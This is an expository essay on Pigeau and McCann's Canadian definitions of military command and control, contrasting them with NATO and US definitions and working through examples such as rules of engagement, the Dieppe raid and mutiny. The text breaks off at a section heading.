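# The Canadian definition of command and control, and how it fits machine-run control

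## Where the Canadian definitions came from

Command and control, or C2, is the military term for a commander's direction of forces and for the people, rules and equipment that make it possible. In the 1990s two Canadian defence scientists, Ross Pigeau and Carol McCann, concluded that nobody had defined either "command" or "control" well, and they wrote their own definitions. Their 2002 article, *Re-conceptualizing Command and Control*, defines command as "the creative expression of human will necessary to accomplish the mission" and control as "those structures and processes devised by command to enable it and to manage risk". Their full framework, the Canadian model, also defines C2 as a single concept and describes what makes a person capable of command.

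On these definitions, command is something people do, and control is what they build to do it. Software seems to fall on the control side. Algorithms, as Pigeau and McCann put it, do not set their own initial conditions, and some person created every structure and process that a military uses. The definitions fit less well when a program carries out the control process itself, for instance by assigning units to tasks or ranking the plans from which a commander will choose. Such a program still counts as control if command devised it to serve command. But a program that determines which reports reach the commander and which plans make the list also helps shape the will it is meant to serve. Whether the Canadian model can describe that situation depends on what Pigeau and McCann meant by each word and what they were reacting against.

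### Some military vocabulary

When a company commander tells a platoon commander to take a hill by one o'clock, and the platoon commander tells the section sergeants, the order follows the chain of command. This is the line of superiors and subordinates along which authority and orders pass down, and along which people answer to their superiors for what they did with them. Commanders at higher levels have a staff, a group of officers who gather information, advise the commander, work out plans and write the orders, but the commander makes the decisions.

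Two kinds of standing instruction limit how the platoon does its task. Rules of engagement set out when and against whom soldiers may use force, such as whether the platoon may fire first at armed men on the slope. Standard operating procedures are written routines for recurring situations, such as reporting a casualty. They save people from solving the same problem twice, and Pigeau and McCann credit them with faster responses and lower risk.

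Commander's intent is the purpose behind an order, including the parts left unstated. Sharpe and English (2002) give an example in *Principles for Change in the Post-Cold War Command and Control*, a study of the Canadian Forces. A commander who says "Take hill x by 1300 hours" also means that the troops should use their resources well and should not kill innocent civilians. If the platoon finds the hill empty and the enemy on the next one, soldiers who know why the commander wanted the hill can act sensibly without asking. Armies that make a principle of giving subordinates the aim and leaving them much of the method call it mission command.

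In the Canadian model, nearly everything in this list counts as control. Procedures and rules of engagement are obvious cases, but Pigeau and McCann say explicitly that the chain of command is a control structure too. This conflicts with the official definitions of the time and with ordinary usage, in which being in the chain of command means having command.

### The NATO and American definitions

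Those definitions came from the glossary that NATO issued in 1988, whose entries Curts and Campbell (2006) reproduce in *Rethinking Command & Control*. Command is the authority that an individual in the armed forces holds for the "direction, coordination, and control of military forces". Control is a narrower authority, which a commander exercises over part of the activities of subordinate organisations, or of organisations "not normally under his command". It includes responsibility for implementing orders. C2 is the authority and direction that "a designated commander" exercises over assigned forces to accomplish their mission. The commander does this through an arrangement of personnel, equipment, communications, facilities and procedures used for "planning, directing, coordinating and controlling" the forces.

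The 1994 edition of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff dictionary defined C2 in almost identical words, except that the commander had to be "properly designated".

Pigeau and McCann call the NATO definitions circular and redundant. NATO defines command as the authority to direct, coordinate and control. It defines control as authority that a commander exercises, sometimes over organisations outside his command, so a reader must already know what a commander is and what it means to be under command. Substituting the second definition into the first makes command the authority to direct, to coordinate, and to exercise part of a commander's authority. The definition of C2 does not resolve this, since it also begins from a commander and counts controlling among the things he does.

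Pigeau and McCann also complain that NATO's definition of C2 merely restates its definition of control at greater length. This is not quite fair, because the C2 entry includes the arrangement of people, equipment and procedures, which the control entry lacks. They themselves cite the same glossary when they list what military control involves.

The criticism that the NATO definitions are circular overlooks their use in multinational forces, where the pressing question is often who may give orders to whom, and how far those orders may go. NATO has a series of terms for grades of authority, including full command, operational control and tactical command. For this purpose, treating control as a partial sort of command may do little harm, even if the definitions depend on each other. But they don't explain what a commander does with the authority, or what he needs in order to do it well. Pigeau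 and McCann objected to this on practical grounds. In *Redefining Command and Control* (2000), they recall their earlier argument that the existing definitions gave neither the military nor industry much guidance on where to spend scarce resources in support of command.

The Canadian definitions avoid this circularity by defining control in terms of command, but not the reverse. The definition of command omits authority, on which all the NATO entries rest. Authority appears later as one of three dimensions of a person's capability. But the definition of command now depends on "creative" and "will", which are not obviously easier words than "authority".

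### A phrase of the computer age

Pigeau and McCann believe that the term "command and control" appeared with the rise of information technology in the 1960s. Their evidence comes from Allan English, a Canadian military historian, who pointed to "Higher Command in War", an address that the British general William Slim gave to the US Command and General Staff College on 8 April 1952. Slim talks at length about command, and also about headquarters and their organisation, but he never uses the word "control". English took this as good evidence that people had once thought of command as the overarching activity, and that "command and control" arrived only with the new technology.

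One speech is not enough to date a phrase, and Slim may simply have preferred the shorter word. But the history that Curts and Campbell tell fits English's reading. In October 1962 the US Department of Defense issued a directive on what it called the World-Wide Military Command and Control System. "Command and control" in this sense was a network that a government could buy and that could break down. During that decade the system consisted of nearly 160 different computer systems at 81 locations, loosely joined and running 30 different general-purpose software applications. Its best-known failure came in June 1967, during the war between Israel and Egypt, when the Joint Chiefs sent five high-priority messages ordering the American reconnaissance ship Liberty further from the coast. None arrived for more than 13 hours. By then Israeli aircraft and patrol boats had attacked the ship, apparently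 by mistake, and killed 34 Americans.

The abbreviation C2 then grew to C3 with communications, C3I with information, and eventually C4ISR. *The Right Tool for the Job*, Day's research paper for the Canadian Forces College, spells this out as command, control, communications, computers, information, surveillance and reconnaissance. All the additions refer to information or to ways of collecting, moving and processing it. Day also argues that developers rushed the latest technology into their equipment, and that theorists then adjusted the theories to justify the expense. Pigeau and McCann had made a related but milder complaint in 2000, that the military had been carried away by the allure of technology and C2 had become hidden behind rigid structure and process.

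Scholars were not much happier with it. In 1988 the defence analyst Gregory Foster published a long review of C2 theory and research, subtitled "The failed quest for a philosophy of command". Pigeau and McCann quote the words "inchoate", "diffuse", "conjectural" and "seemingly random" from it. A year earlier, in the keynote talk *The Quest for a C3 Theory*, Levis and Athans (1987) of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had been more positive. They saw ten years of real progress and some concepts that appeared to be fundamental. But they also granted that a complete theory had yet to come, so their view differed from Foster's mainly in tone.

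No common theory emerged later either, and Day lists several rival schemes. Martin van Creveld, the historian whose *Command in War* much of the professional literature follows, sorts the elements of command into organisation, procedures and technical means. David Alberts and Richard Hayes classify approaches to C2 by who holds the right to decide, how participants interact and how widely information spreads. Raymond Bjorklund offers five attributes of an ideal system, with 21 sub-attributes. Day concludes that a reader could use any of these schemes to judge a C2 system, since the field has not settled on one.

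### Toronto, 1993

The Canadian work began in 1993, when the Defence and Civil Institute of Environmental Medicine in Toronto, a government laboratory that later became Defence Research and Development Canada's Toronto centre, asked Pigeau and McCann to set up a research programme on C2. They spent a year reading books and journals, consulting colleagues in Canada and abroad, interviewing commanders from all the services, going to military conferences and sitting in on meetings at the defence department's directorates that were developing C2 systems. They write that at the end of the year they realised Foster had been right, and that neither soldiers nor researchers agreed on what the basic words meant.

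So they started from scratch, "exasperated but undaunted" by their own account, and looked for concepts consistent enough to support a research programme. Their fundamental assumption was that only humans command. This seemed self-evident to them, but in 2002 they remarked that little effort had gone into working out what it implied for organisations or technology.

No single paper contains the whole framework. The main steps were these:

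- 1995, *Putting "Command" Back into Command and Control*, for a conference in Ottawa: the complaint that research had neglected the human side of C2, and the separation of command, a human attribute, from control, a matter of process, system or organisation.
- 1996, *Taking Command of C2*, for a symposium in England: a detailed critique of the NATO definitions, and a new definition of C2 as the establishment of common intent to achieve coordinated action.
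- 1999, *Clarifying the Concepts of Control and of Command*, for a symposium at the US Naval War College: competency, authority and responsibility as the three dimensions of command capability, with the region in which they balance.
- 2000, *Redefining Command and Control*, a chapter in the book *The Human in Command*: the ways in which intent spreads among people, and what the new definition of C2 implies for organisational structure and leadership.
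- 2002, *Re-conceptualizing Command and Control*, in the Canadian Military Journal: the fullest statement of the two separate definitions and of the three dimensions, with a warning about giving authority to automated systems. It leaves the definition of C2 for another occasion.
- 2006, a chapter on common intent in *The Operational Art* (2006): two further conditions for sharing intent, comparable reasoning ability and comparable commitment to the mission.

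Sources give different dates for the second paper. The notes to the 2002 article give 1995, but the authors' chapters of 2000 and 2006 give 1996, as do Curts and Campbell.

The stated purpose of control changed in these years. Curts and Campbell, citing the papers of the 1990s, give control as the structures and processes that command devises "to manage risk", and Day quotes the 1999 paper to the same effect. The 2002 article includes the words "to enable it", where "it" is command. So does the summary by Sharpe and English, who worked from a paper that Pigeau and McCann had prepared for a retreat of senior defence staff. Under the shorter definition, control is chiefly a safeguard, and a planning tool that helps a commander think of something new would fit only awkwardly, as a way of reducing the risk of failure. Under the longer definition, control is also meant to help command, so software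 that hampers the commander fails at part of what control is for.

The model won support in Canada fairly quickly. Sharpe and English recommended it as a very promising basis for the Canadian Forces' thinking about C2, and Day argued that all Canadian doctrine on the subject should rest on it. Both endorsements came from people close to the work. English is the historian who had noticed Slim's silence about control, and Day wrote as an officer on a course at the staff college. Sharpe and English also describe the theory as based on empirical evidence, but Pigeau and McCann claimed less at the time. In 2002 Pigeau and McCann wrote that they had only recently begun collecting data to validate their work, and they left the exact relationship among the three dimensions to be measured later. By then they could offer concepts that were consistent with one another and drew on a year of interviews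 and reading.

Outside Canada, the NATO Command and Control Centre of Excellence's *Generating a Conceptual Framework on Command and Control* (2020) cites the two Canadians for the idea that adopting a structure reduces an endless range of possible solutions to a manageable one. The idea comes from their account of control, not command.

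## What control means in the Canadian model

Pigeau and McCann explain control before command because they think it helps to describe first what command is not. In their 2002 article, control includes the military's standard operating procedures, rules of engagement, regulations, law, organisation, policies, doctrine, training programmes and equipment, including its sensors and weapons. All of these count as control because each is either a structure or a process.

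### Structure and process

A structure is a framework of related concepts or physical objects that defines and classifies some larger thing. Pigeau and McCann's first example is a bridge, whose girders, cables and trusses together form something that spans a space. Their second is an organisation, whose departments of personnel, administration and production together supply a product or service. Choosing to build a bridge rules out nearly all of the endless ways to cross a gap and leaves a manageable number of options. Military structures, such as databases that describe terrain and the order of battle (the list of units in a force with their strength and equipment), narrow a mission in the same way.

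Structure therefore reduces uncertainty by "bounding the problem space", and also by increasing order, which Pigeau and McCann gloss as meaningfulness. They cite the psychologist W. R. Garner, whose 1962 book on uncertainty and structure drew on information theory, where uncertainty grows with the number of alternatives. Suppose a patrol reports three tanks of a certain type on a road at night. A staff officer can make little of the report without an order of battle, which shows that only two enemy battalions have that type of tank. If this reduces sixteen equally likely explanations to two, the uncertainty falls from four bits to one. Pigeau and McCann don't measure uncertainty this way, and real explanations are seldom equally likely. But their account does need the true explanation to be among the two that remain. If the order of battle is out of date and rules out the true explanation,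 the officer becomes more certain of a wrong one.

A process is a set of regulated procedures that allows a structure to do work. A battle group, for example, is a structure that needs processes to achieve anything. Its plan is the process by which it conducts an operation, and its rules of engagement are the process that regulates how it may use its power. Processes mainly remove uncertainty about what other people will do. If every section reports casualties in the same way, the headquarters knows what information the next message will contain and the medics know what to bring.

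The line between structures and processes is not sharp. Day, summarising the papers of the 1990s, lists orders as structures, and doctrine and software as processes. The 2002 article treats a plan as a process, though a plan also divides up ground and tasks, as an organisation chart does. This matters little because the definition of control covers both.

### Why the chain of command counts as control

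Pigeau and McCann acknowledge that their list seems to leave nothing for command, especially as it includes the chain of command. They include it because it is a structure, a set of relationships between posts. It determines which person can order a platoon to move and how the order reaches the platoon. People invented this structure and can change it, as Canada did on 1 February 2006, when Canada Command began work as one of four new operational commands. In the Canadian model, Canada Command was a control structure.

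A military needs its members to act creatively, and it needs to keep them from doing so in all directions at once. The chain of command serves both needs, because the post of commander gives a person authority to act and puts that person under superiors who can limit the action. Pigeau and McCann regard traditions, professional ethics, self-discipline and military justice as other mechanisms for the same purpose.

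Canadian doctrine at the time, like the NATO glossary, treated control as a share of authority that a commander may delegate. *Command and Control Systems*, a Canadian Forces College paper from the late 1990s, gives the example of a ship's captain who hands control of the ship's movements to the navigator, either for training or to simplify collision-avoidance procedures. It describes such delegation as a way to reduce uncertainty by constraining or subdividing a problem, which is very close to what Pigeau and McCann say of structure. In their vocabulary, this arrangement is control, but a navigator who has to invent a manoeuvre to escape a collision is commanding, whatever the captain delegated. The two uses of "control" therefore do not match exactly.

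*The Failed Thermostat* (The Strategy Bridge, 2018) uses "control" in another sense, as the ability to manage what one commands. An officer who reports having "lost control" means it this way. In the Canadian model, by contrast, there is control if the manuals, the network and the organisation are in place, even if the units do nothing that anyone intended.

### Thermostats and air defence

Engineers use "control" more narrowly. In cybernetic control, a mechanism compares an outcome with a goal and acts to reduce the difference. A household thermostat set to 20 degrees measures the air, registers 17 and switches on the heating. It keeps measuring and switches the heating off when the room reaches 20. Pigeau and McCann treat nuclear power stations as a complex example of the same kind of control.

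An air defence system has many feedback loops. Its radar follows an aircraft by comparing the expected position with the position of the latest echo and correcting the track. A guided missile repeatedly corrects its course as it closes on the target. But people, rather than these loops, settle which aircraft to treat as hostile, which corridors friendly aircraft should fly in, who may give permission to fire, and what the crew does when the radar fails. They do this beforehand through procedures, rules of engagement and the organisation of the batteries. Military control includes these arrangements as well as the feedback loops, which is why Pigeau and McCann call cybernetic control a subset of military control.

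Taken literally, the claim is too strong, because a thermostat in a private kitchen is not part of any military's control. It holds for the feedback systems that a military uses. Pigeau and McCann describe processes in general as mechanisms for invoking and controlling action "in the cybernetic sense", which would make every process a feedback loop. That is also too strong, because rules of engagement have no sensor. They become part of a loop only when somebody checks what soldiers did against the rules and corrects them.

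In a note they also mention William Powers's perceptual control theory, in which a perception, not an outcome, is compared with the goal. Air defence is similar because the system works on tracks. If a track carries the wrong identity, good feedback will guide the missile accurately to the wrong aircraft, so military control fails even though the cybernetic part has worked.

### The definition phrase by phrase

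The wording of the definition changed more than once. *Command and Control Systems* reports that in 1995 Pigeau and McCann defined control as pre-defined processes working within a pre-defined structure, "whose purpose is to efficiently accomplish goals". This version mentions neither command nor risk, and an automated car factory would satisfy it. Day takes the wording about managing risk from the 1999 paper, but Curts and Campbell credit it to the papers of 1995, 1996 and 1999. If *Command and Control Systems* reports the 1995 wording accurately, Curts and Campbell have merged two versions.

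For Pigeau and McCann, "devised by command" means only that some individual or group, at some point, put in the time and effort to devise something. That need not be a commander, because they believe that anyone in the military can command. The condition does exclude natural features. A boundary line on a map counts as control, but a river is terrain, even though it narrows a battalion's options just as effectively.

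A contractor's engineer is a harder case because command is creative will directed at a mission. An engineer who designs a radio for sale is being creative but may have no mission in mind. The military could be said to devise the control when it selects the radio, issues it and writes the procedures for its use. Pigeau and McCann refer to structures and processes "put in place by the military", which fits this reading. They also allow that people may invent control indirectly, which would let the engineer's work count too. Either reading works fairly well for a radio, which stays as its designers left it. The phrase will be harder to apply to software that keeps learning after delivery.

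The phrase "to enable it", added by 2002, changes how one judges tighter control. Suppose a headquarters requires its own approval for every artillery mission, and fewer shells land in the wrong place. Under the 1999 wording this is better control, provided that the delay does not itself endanger the mission. Under the 2002 wording the headquarters must also consider what its battalion commanders can no longer do on their own initiative. A control that fails this test is still control, because the definition depends on the purpose for which people devised it. Pigeau and McCann themselves write of over-control, which would make no sense if control were enabling by definition.

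"To manage risk" refers chiefly to the risk of failing to reach a satisfactory solution to the mission problem. Day, citing the 1995 paper, names some sources of that risk: unpredictable weather, a thinking adversary, and people who don't follow the procedures. Risk was evidently part of the discussion before it entered the definition. Including people who don't follow the procedures is awkward, because control then has to guard against failures in the use of control. A military's own creativity is also a risk, because Pigeau and McCann warn that unrestrained initiative can end in organisational chaos.

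Some controls seem to manage a risk other than failing at the written task. For example, a rule against firing near a hospital may make a hill harder to take. Such rules fit the definition only if the mission includes its unstated limits, so that taking the hill by shelling the hospital would not be a satisfactory solution. This reading is consistent with what Pigeau and McCann say elsewhere about intent, but it makes the mission much larger than the written task.

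The shorter formula was still in use after the change. In 2006 the introduction to *The Operational Art* summarised a chapter by Major-General Daniel Gosselin, who argued that Canadian decision-making for expeditions had become centralised at the expense of mission command. According to the summary, if the Canadian Forces wanted mission command on such operations, they had to make managing risk the key factor in developing control structures and processes. That is a strange remedy for centralisation unless the risks include leaving subordinates too little freedom. The longer definition covers that danger under enabling command, so nobody has to treat it as a risk.

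### What control costs

Every structure excludes its alternatives, some of which may have suited the problem better. According to Pigeau and McCann, all control, including good control, reduces flexibility in this way. They also rank the forms of control by formality and rigidity. Equipment and software are the most rigid, followed by plans and rules of engagement, while organisational structure and doctrine are somewhat more flexible. Day reports their view from 1995 that automating a process only makes it more inflexible.

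The ranking makes sense at the moment of use, because an officer can interpret a doctrine manual with some judgement, while a program runs as written. It is less convincing as a ranking of how hard each is to change. According to *Command and Control Systems*, the Canadian navy's frigates received about two revisions of their combat software a year, and few armies rewrite their doctrine that often. Hardware could take far longer. The Canadian army's Iris radio system, begun in 1978, was still not in operational use twenty years later, partly for budgetary reasons.

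Designers also have to build assumptions into control about what resources, surroundings and adversary are typical. Pigeau and McCann argue that the more complex the system, the more assumptions it contains. Day gives the simple example of a radio, taken from their 1996 paper. Its designers must decide whether it will work somewhere clean, dry and free of interference, or somewhere wet and dirty where an enemy is jamming it. They also make assumptions that may go unnoticed, such as that operators know the difference between two frequency bands or have hands of a certain minimum size.

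An air defence system contains many assumptions. Day describes how NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence organisation, spent the Cold War developing detailed chains of command and extensive checklists for responding to hostile Soviet action. On 11 September 2001, the attack came from hijacked airliners. Pigeau and McCann, writing soon afterwards, called the attacks immoral but also a perfect example of human will expressed creatively. To them, the attacks showed that people with simple methods could undermine a sophisticated control system. An adversary can deliberately look for the assumptions in a system that are false.

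The resulting weakness is brittleness, which means a system works well under the conditions its designers had in mind and badly outside them. Pigeau and McCann say that the match between control and situation has never been exact, and that existing control is much less likely to fit as militaries take on a wider range of operations. Control that fits badly can even increase the risk it was meant to reduce.

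*Command and Control Systems* gives an older example, from the Somme in 1916. The British commander, Douglas Haig, kept the centralised system that had given him precision while his army trained, assembled and deployed, hoping it would also eliminate uncertainty in battle. The system relied on telephones, whose fixed lines were hard to move and easy for the enemy to destroy. His tactical commanders were ordered to wait by the telephone, so they could not advance with their troops or coordinate with each other.

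Control needs upkeep even when the enemy and the surroundings stay the same. Pigeau and McCann note that people must keep changing, interpreting and sometimes reinventing their structures and processes. Curts and Campbell give an example from a 1996 American exercise, which Lieutenant General John Fairfield of the US Air Force described that October. The software that generated and distributed the air-tasking order, the schedule that assigns aircraft to missions, stopped working because a commercial licence had expired. The company that sold it no longer employed the programmer and could not reconstruct his code. The air force found him in the telephone book, and he explained how the lockout worked.

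Written policy also has to be kept up to date. Curts and Campbell note that in the autumn of 2005 the Pentagon's only directive on command and control policy dated from 1971 and covered the World-Wide Military Command and Control System, whose computer network the department had switched off in August 1996. A revision appeared in January 2006. They add that, by all accounts, American forces conducted C2 better in the ten years between the shutdown and the revision than ever before, and they wonder whether the lack of a strong policy helped.

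### Rules of engagement on the wrong mission

Suppose a battalion is watching a ceasefire line between two armies that have both agreed to its presence. Its rules of engagement permit force only in self-defence. These rules suit the mission because they reduce the risk that a nervous soldier will fire at one side and end the ceasefire, which is the most likely way for the mission to fail. The rules also enable command, since a lieutenant who knows the limits can handle an argument at a checkpoint without calling headquarters.

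Now the battalion receives orders to protect a town some way behind the line, but its rules don't change. Militiamen arrive and begin to drive people out of their houses, taking care not to threaten the soldiers. The lieutenant checks the rules and finds no permission to fire. Nobody has disobeyed, and the process is working as designed. But the people who designed it assumed that any violence that mattered would be aimed at the battalion, which is no longer true. Day describes a similar worst case, in which soldiers who may use force only to defend themselves may have to sacrifice the mission.

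These rules are still control under the Canadian definition, because command devised them for the right purposes. They still reduce the risk of starting a fight, but they now increase the risk of failing the mission and prevent the lieutenant from doing all that the situation requires. The lieutenant can ask for new rules, but the militia may act before they arrive. Or the lieutenant can place soldiers in the doorways, so that any attack on the residents is also an attack on the soldiers. This stretches the meaning of self-defence in a way that command had not foreseen.

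Rules can also be too permissive. Those written for open war, which allow soldiers to fire on anyone in enemy uniform, would be disastrous on the ceasefire line. A restrictive rule, though, may be deliberate. The government that sent the battalion may have considered the militia and decided that it would rather lose the town than enter the war. In that case the rules are exactly what it intended, and the order to protect the town doesn't fit. The lieutenant, who has only the text of the rules, can't tell whether the government made this decision or overlooked the question.

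## What command means in the Canadian model

Pigeau and McCann define command as "the creative expression of human will necessary to accomplish the mission". A lieutenant on a ceasefire line who posts soldiers in doorways to protect a town is commanding in this sense. Nobody ordered it, and the rules of engagement don't mention it. The lieutenant showed creativity in thinking of it and will in trying it, and did it for the sake of the mission. A lieutenant who waited for new rules would only have been operating control that other people had devised.

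### Creativity

Pigeau and McCann take their meaning of "creative" from the psychologist D. W. MacKinnon, who in 1962 described creativity as a process extended in time and marked by originality, adaptiveness and realization. An idea is original if it is novel, adaptive if it addresses some problem, and realized if somebody develops it fully. By this test, the plan for the doorways becomes creative only when soldiers are standing in them, not when a lieutenant thinks of it.

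Pigeau and McCann insist that creativity is not confined to geniuses or intellectuals. People use it when they talk their way through a checkpoint or work out another route home from the office. One epigraph to *Redefining Command and Control* is a report on Canadian peacekeepers in Bosnia who were taking food to elderly people cut off by snow. When the vehicles could go no further, the soldiers filled their rucksacks and ran up the road. Carrying food in a rucksack is not a new idea, so if this is creative, "original" must mean new to the plan or to the people in that situation. Pigeau and McCann never say so outright, but their everyday examples make little sense otherwise.

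In the Canadian model, creativity is the most important requirement for command, because without it command would have to treat "every new problem as an instance of an older one". The support offered is a remark by the American military writer S. L. A. Marshall that 60 percent of the art of command is the ability to anticipate and 40 percent the ability to improvise. The percentages are figurative, but Marshall gives the larger share to anticipation, which may come from long experience of similar cases as easily as from invention. The quotation therefore supports the importance of adaptability better than it supports putting creativity first.

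### Will, and working to rule

The definition also requires will, because a creative person may still do nothing. Pigeau and McCann describe will, or "diligent purposefulness", as the ability to reach one's own decision together with the determination to act on it despite opposition. Lieutenant-General Raymond Crabbe, whom they quote, stresses determination, saying that a commander must be resolute and keep impediments from becoming "showstoppers". But reaching one's own decision matters as much. A soldier who runs at a machine gun only because a sergeant is screaming at him shows determination, but the sergeant made the decision.

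Armies that practise mission command have long wanted soldiers to use both their will and their intelligence. *Mission Command when waging cyber operations*, by Josefsson, Anderson and colleagues, quotes a German military article of 1906 that rejected soldiers "without a will of their own". The article called for self-confident men who would use their whole intelligence to serve the senior commander's intent.

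Will needs motivation and opportunity. To illustrate motivation, Pigeau and McCann use the car assembly line, where policies, checklists and procedures regulate nearly everything the workers do. Workers who want to hurt the company without striking can work to rule, doing exactly what the written rules require and nothing else. Production slows or stops, because no set of rules covers all the small problems that workers normally solve out of good will. The workers are as creative as before, but they have withdrawn the motivation to use their creativity for the company.

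The last three words matter because working to rule is also an ingenious plan, which somebody thought of and a whole workforce carries out with discipline in the face of opposition. From the union's side it looks very much like command. The workers have lost their motivation towards the employer's mission, and a military has the same problem with soldiers who put their resourcefulness and determination into something other than the operation.

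A force gives its people opportunity by providing resources, such as equipment and time, and the freedom to decide how to use them. *Redefining Command and Control* takes an epigraph from the memoirs of General E. L. M. Burns, who commanded 1st Canadian Corps in Italy in the Second World War. Burns gave his divisional commanders as much liberty as he could, although he sometimes thought their methods could have been better. He thought they would carry out their own plan with more vigour than a potentially better one from above. If he was right, taking away people's opportunity also weakens their motivation. Pigeau and McCann similarly warn that over-control demotivates people.

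The Canadian model is less clear about whether motivation and opportunity are conditions for having will or only for expressing it. At one point they are necessary for the "expression" of will, but a page or so later will itself "requires both". A captured officer who spends two years looking for a way out of a locked camp has no opportunity, yet few people would say that the officer has no will. The first version is better, and it agrees with the definition of command as the expression of will rather than the mere possession of it.

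### Commanding and controlling

The nouns "command" and "control" have matching verbs in the Canadian model, and they mark a difference between kinds of act. Commanding is creatively expressing will to accomplish the mission. Controlling is enabling command and managing risk by means of structures and processes that already exist. Pigeau and McCann set the two side by side in a table, which comes to this:

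| Commanding | Controlling |
|---|---|
| Creating new structures and processes when they are needed | Monitoring structures and processes once they are running |
| Starting and stopping control, and setting the conditions for doing so | Carrying out procedures that already exist |
| Changing structures and processes when the situation demands it | Adjusting procedures according to an existing plan |

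The two halves are most alike in the last row. Gunners who see their shells land short and correct the range by drill are adjusting. A battery commander who sees that the infantry is in trouble, abandons the fire plan and uses smoke shells to hide a withdrawal is changing the plan in a way nobody had provided for.

The verbs "commanding" and "controlling" are easy to confuse with the nouns "command" and "control". A manual is control, writing it is commanding, and following it is controlling. Josefsson and colleagues adopt the Canadian definitions for their study of cyber operations, but they present the definition of controlling as the definition of control. Their "control" is therefore an activity, while in the original it is a set of things that people have made.

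One person often both commands and controls within a few minutes. The military's Operational Planning Process, a standard procedure for choosing a course of action (a candidate plan for the mission), involves both, though it looks like pure controlling. Pigeau and McCann point out that somebody has to start the process, devise the candidate plans and set the criteria for judging them. Scoring the plans against those criteria is much closer to controlling.

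### The hard cases

In the Canadian model, firing a rifle is an example of an act that mixes command and control. The decision to fire the first shot is commanding, because the shooter has to ask whether the conditions are right, whether it is safe, and whether he or she is ready to accept responsibility for hitting or missing. Further shots at the same target are controlling, because the shooter watches where they land and corrects the aim. If a second person says when to start and stop, that person commands and the shooter controls.

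It is unclear what makes firing the first shot creative. A sentry who fires at the first man over the wall invents nothing, so he would probably fail MacKinnon's test of originality. Either the creativity lies in judging the conditions, which no rule settles completely, or starting an action counts as command whether or not it is creative. The table suggests the second explanation, but the definition requires the first because it describes command as creative.

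Pigeau and McCann classify relaying an order unchanged as controlling, though an outsider would see an officer giving orders as a textbook case of command. If a company commander orders a platoon commander to take a hill by one o'clock, and the platoon commander passes the order to the section sergeants word for word, the platoon commander is controlling because he or she has added nothing. Commanding occurs only if someone in the chain interprets the order and alters it to suit the situation before passing it on.

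"Alters" seems too strong, because a platoon commander might study the ground, consider attacking later, and conclude that the order is right as it stands. This officer has judged the conditions just as the rifleman did, yet the sergeants hear the same words that a careless officer would have repeated. To be consistent with the rifle case, the model should treat the judgement as commanding and the repetition as controlling. The drawback is that nobody could tell from the message alone whether the officer had commanded or controlled.

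Pigeau and McCann say that only humans can command, but that people can also choose to work as extensions of an existing control system. On the assembly line that choice was a form of protest, but in a military it is often the best thing to do, because inventing a solution that already exists wastes effort. A battalion commander who receives a casualty report and uses the standard evacuation procedure is mostly controlling, and doing it well. Deciding that the procedure fits the case is still a small act of command, unless the procedure itself specifies when to begin. A commander who improvised an evacuation just to be original would be exercising more command, but would serve the wounded less well.

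The Canadian definition of command does not mention subordinates, although in ordinary usage a person commands somebody or something. Under this definition, a pilot in a single-seat fighter who finds the planned approach blocked and works out another is commanding, even with nobody to give orders to. So is a soldier cut off from the rest of the section who finds a way to carry on with the task. Both still use control, in the form of an aircraft, a rifle, training and rules of engagement.

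The private who takes charge comes from the Dieppe raid of 1942. *Redefining Command and Control* takes another of its epigraphs from a memorandum by a Canadian historical officer, which records that a Private Haggard took over when no non-commissioned officer was leading. With the help of a Private Berthelot, who had a Bren light machine gun, Haggard organised an attack on a position that turned out to hold about 50 enemy soldiers with four machine guns. Haggard had the motivation, and the lack of a sergeant gave him the opportunity. He commanded because he devised the attack and made it happen, although he did not outrank Berthelot.

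### Anyone can command

Haggard's case fits the model. Pigeau and McCann hold that every human being can express will creatively in the service of the mission, to an extent that depends on talent. Anyone in a force, from the newest recruit to the most senior general, is therefore capable of command. They consider this arguably the most important and most controversial implication of their definitions.

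In the Canadian model, the ability to command is spread through the whole force, which raises the question of what commanders are for. The model treats the post of commander, like the chain of command it belongs to, as a control structure that harnesses this ability. The force officially expects creative behaviour from whoever holds the post, but only hopes for it from others. This makes it more likely that somebody will act when action is needed. The holder also has to answer for what he or she does.

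A person can therefore occupy the post without commanding. A colonel who spends a day forwarding messages from division to the companies is still the commander but has hardly commanded. Haggard, by contrast, commanded without occupying the post.

The separation is hard to maintain in practice, even for people who accept it. In *The Future of Command and Control in the Canadian Forces*, O'Reilly adopts the Canadian definitions and notes how different they are from many traditional ones, which rest on authority. But when he turns to history, he looks for creative expression in the decisions that commanders make or fail to make, and his subjects are Napoleon and the Prussian army's leaders. He ends up applying a definition meant to cover everyone to the people at the top, perhaps because generals leave more records than privates do.

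Command may also be a less useful word if it applies to everybody. A stranger who arrives at a roadblock and asks who is in command wants to know who holds the post, and the answer "all of us, potentially" doesn't help. The Canadian model can express the stranger's question, but only by restating it as a question about control. Pigeau and McCann use a separate word, commandership, for what is specific to commanders, and wrote another paper on it.

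### Mutineers and hijackers

Unlike the American definition, the Canadian definition of command does not mention the law. An article on commandership in Small Wars Journal gives the American definition as the authority that a commander "lawfully exercises over subordinates by virtue of rank or assignment". If a sergeant locks up the company commander and leads the company away from the front, this cannot be command under the American definition, but it could be under the Canadian one, because the sergeant has a plan, the will to carry it through, and soldiers who follow.

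Only the words "the mission" could exclude the sergeant. If they refer to the task that superiors assigned, a sergeant who abandons the front is not commanding, but one who locks up a drunken captain to hold the front as ordered is. If they refer to any purpose a group has adopted, both sergeants command. Day, citing the 1999 paper, writes "a given mission", which does not specify who gives it.

The wider reading fits the rest of what Pigeau and McCann wrote. They use the word "command" for guerrilla groups, paramilitaries and cults, where they say it rests almost entirely on authority that followers grant informally. They also write that creativity "is expected and condoned only within the bounds of legal and moral guidelines", but that describes what a military accepts from its members and doesn't limit what "command" means. So a mutineer may well be exercising command, even though the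 army may court-martial the mutineer for it.

A drawback of this definition is that a private cannot use it to decide which of two sergeants to obey. Legal definitions exist in large part to settle such questions, but the Canadian model leaves them to control, through rank, appointment and military law. The advantage is that Haggard's attack and the mutiny can both count as command, even though the law treats them quite differently.

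Pigeau and McCann take the same position to an extreme when they treat the attacks of 11 September 2001 as an expression of creative human will. Their remark appears in a note about what human command can do, so they mean that the attacks were an example of command, not just ingenuity.

In the Canadian model, even mass murder can involve command. Many readers will dislike this because soldiers use the word respectfully, but an officer predicting what an adversary will do next must allow for invention and resolve on the other side. If only lawful or decent causes could have command, two officers who agreed on every fact about an enemy force could still disagree about whether anyone commanded it. The moral question falls under responsibility, one of three dimensions that describe how capable of command a person is.

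### Acts that fail, and acts that are barely creative

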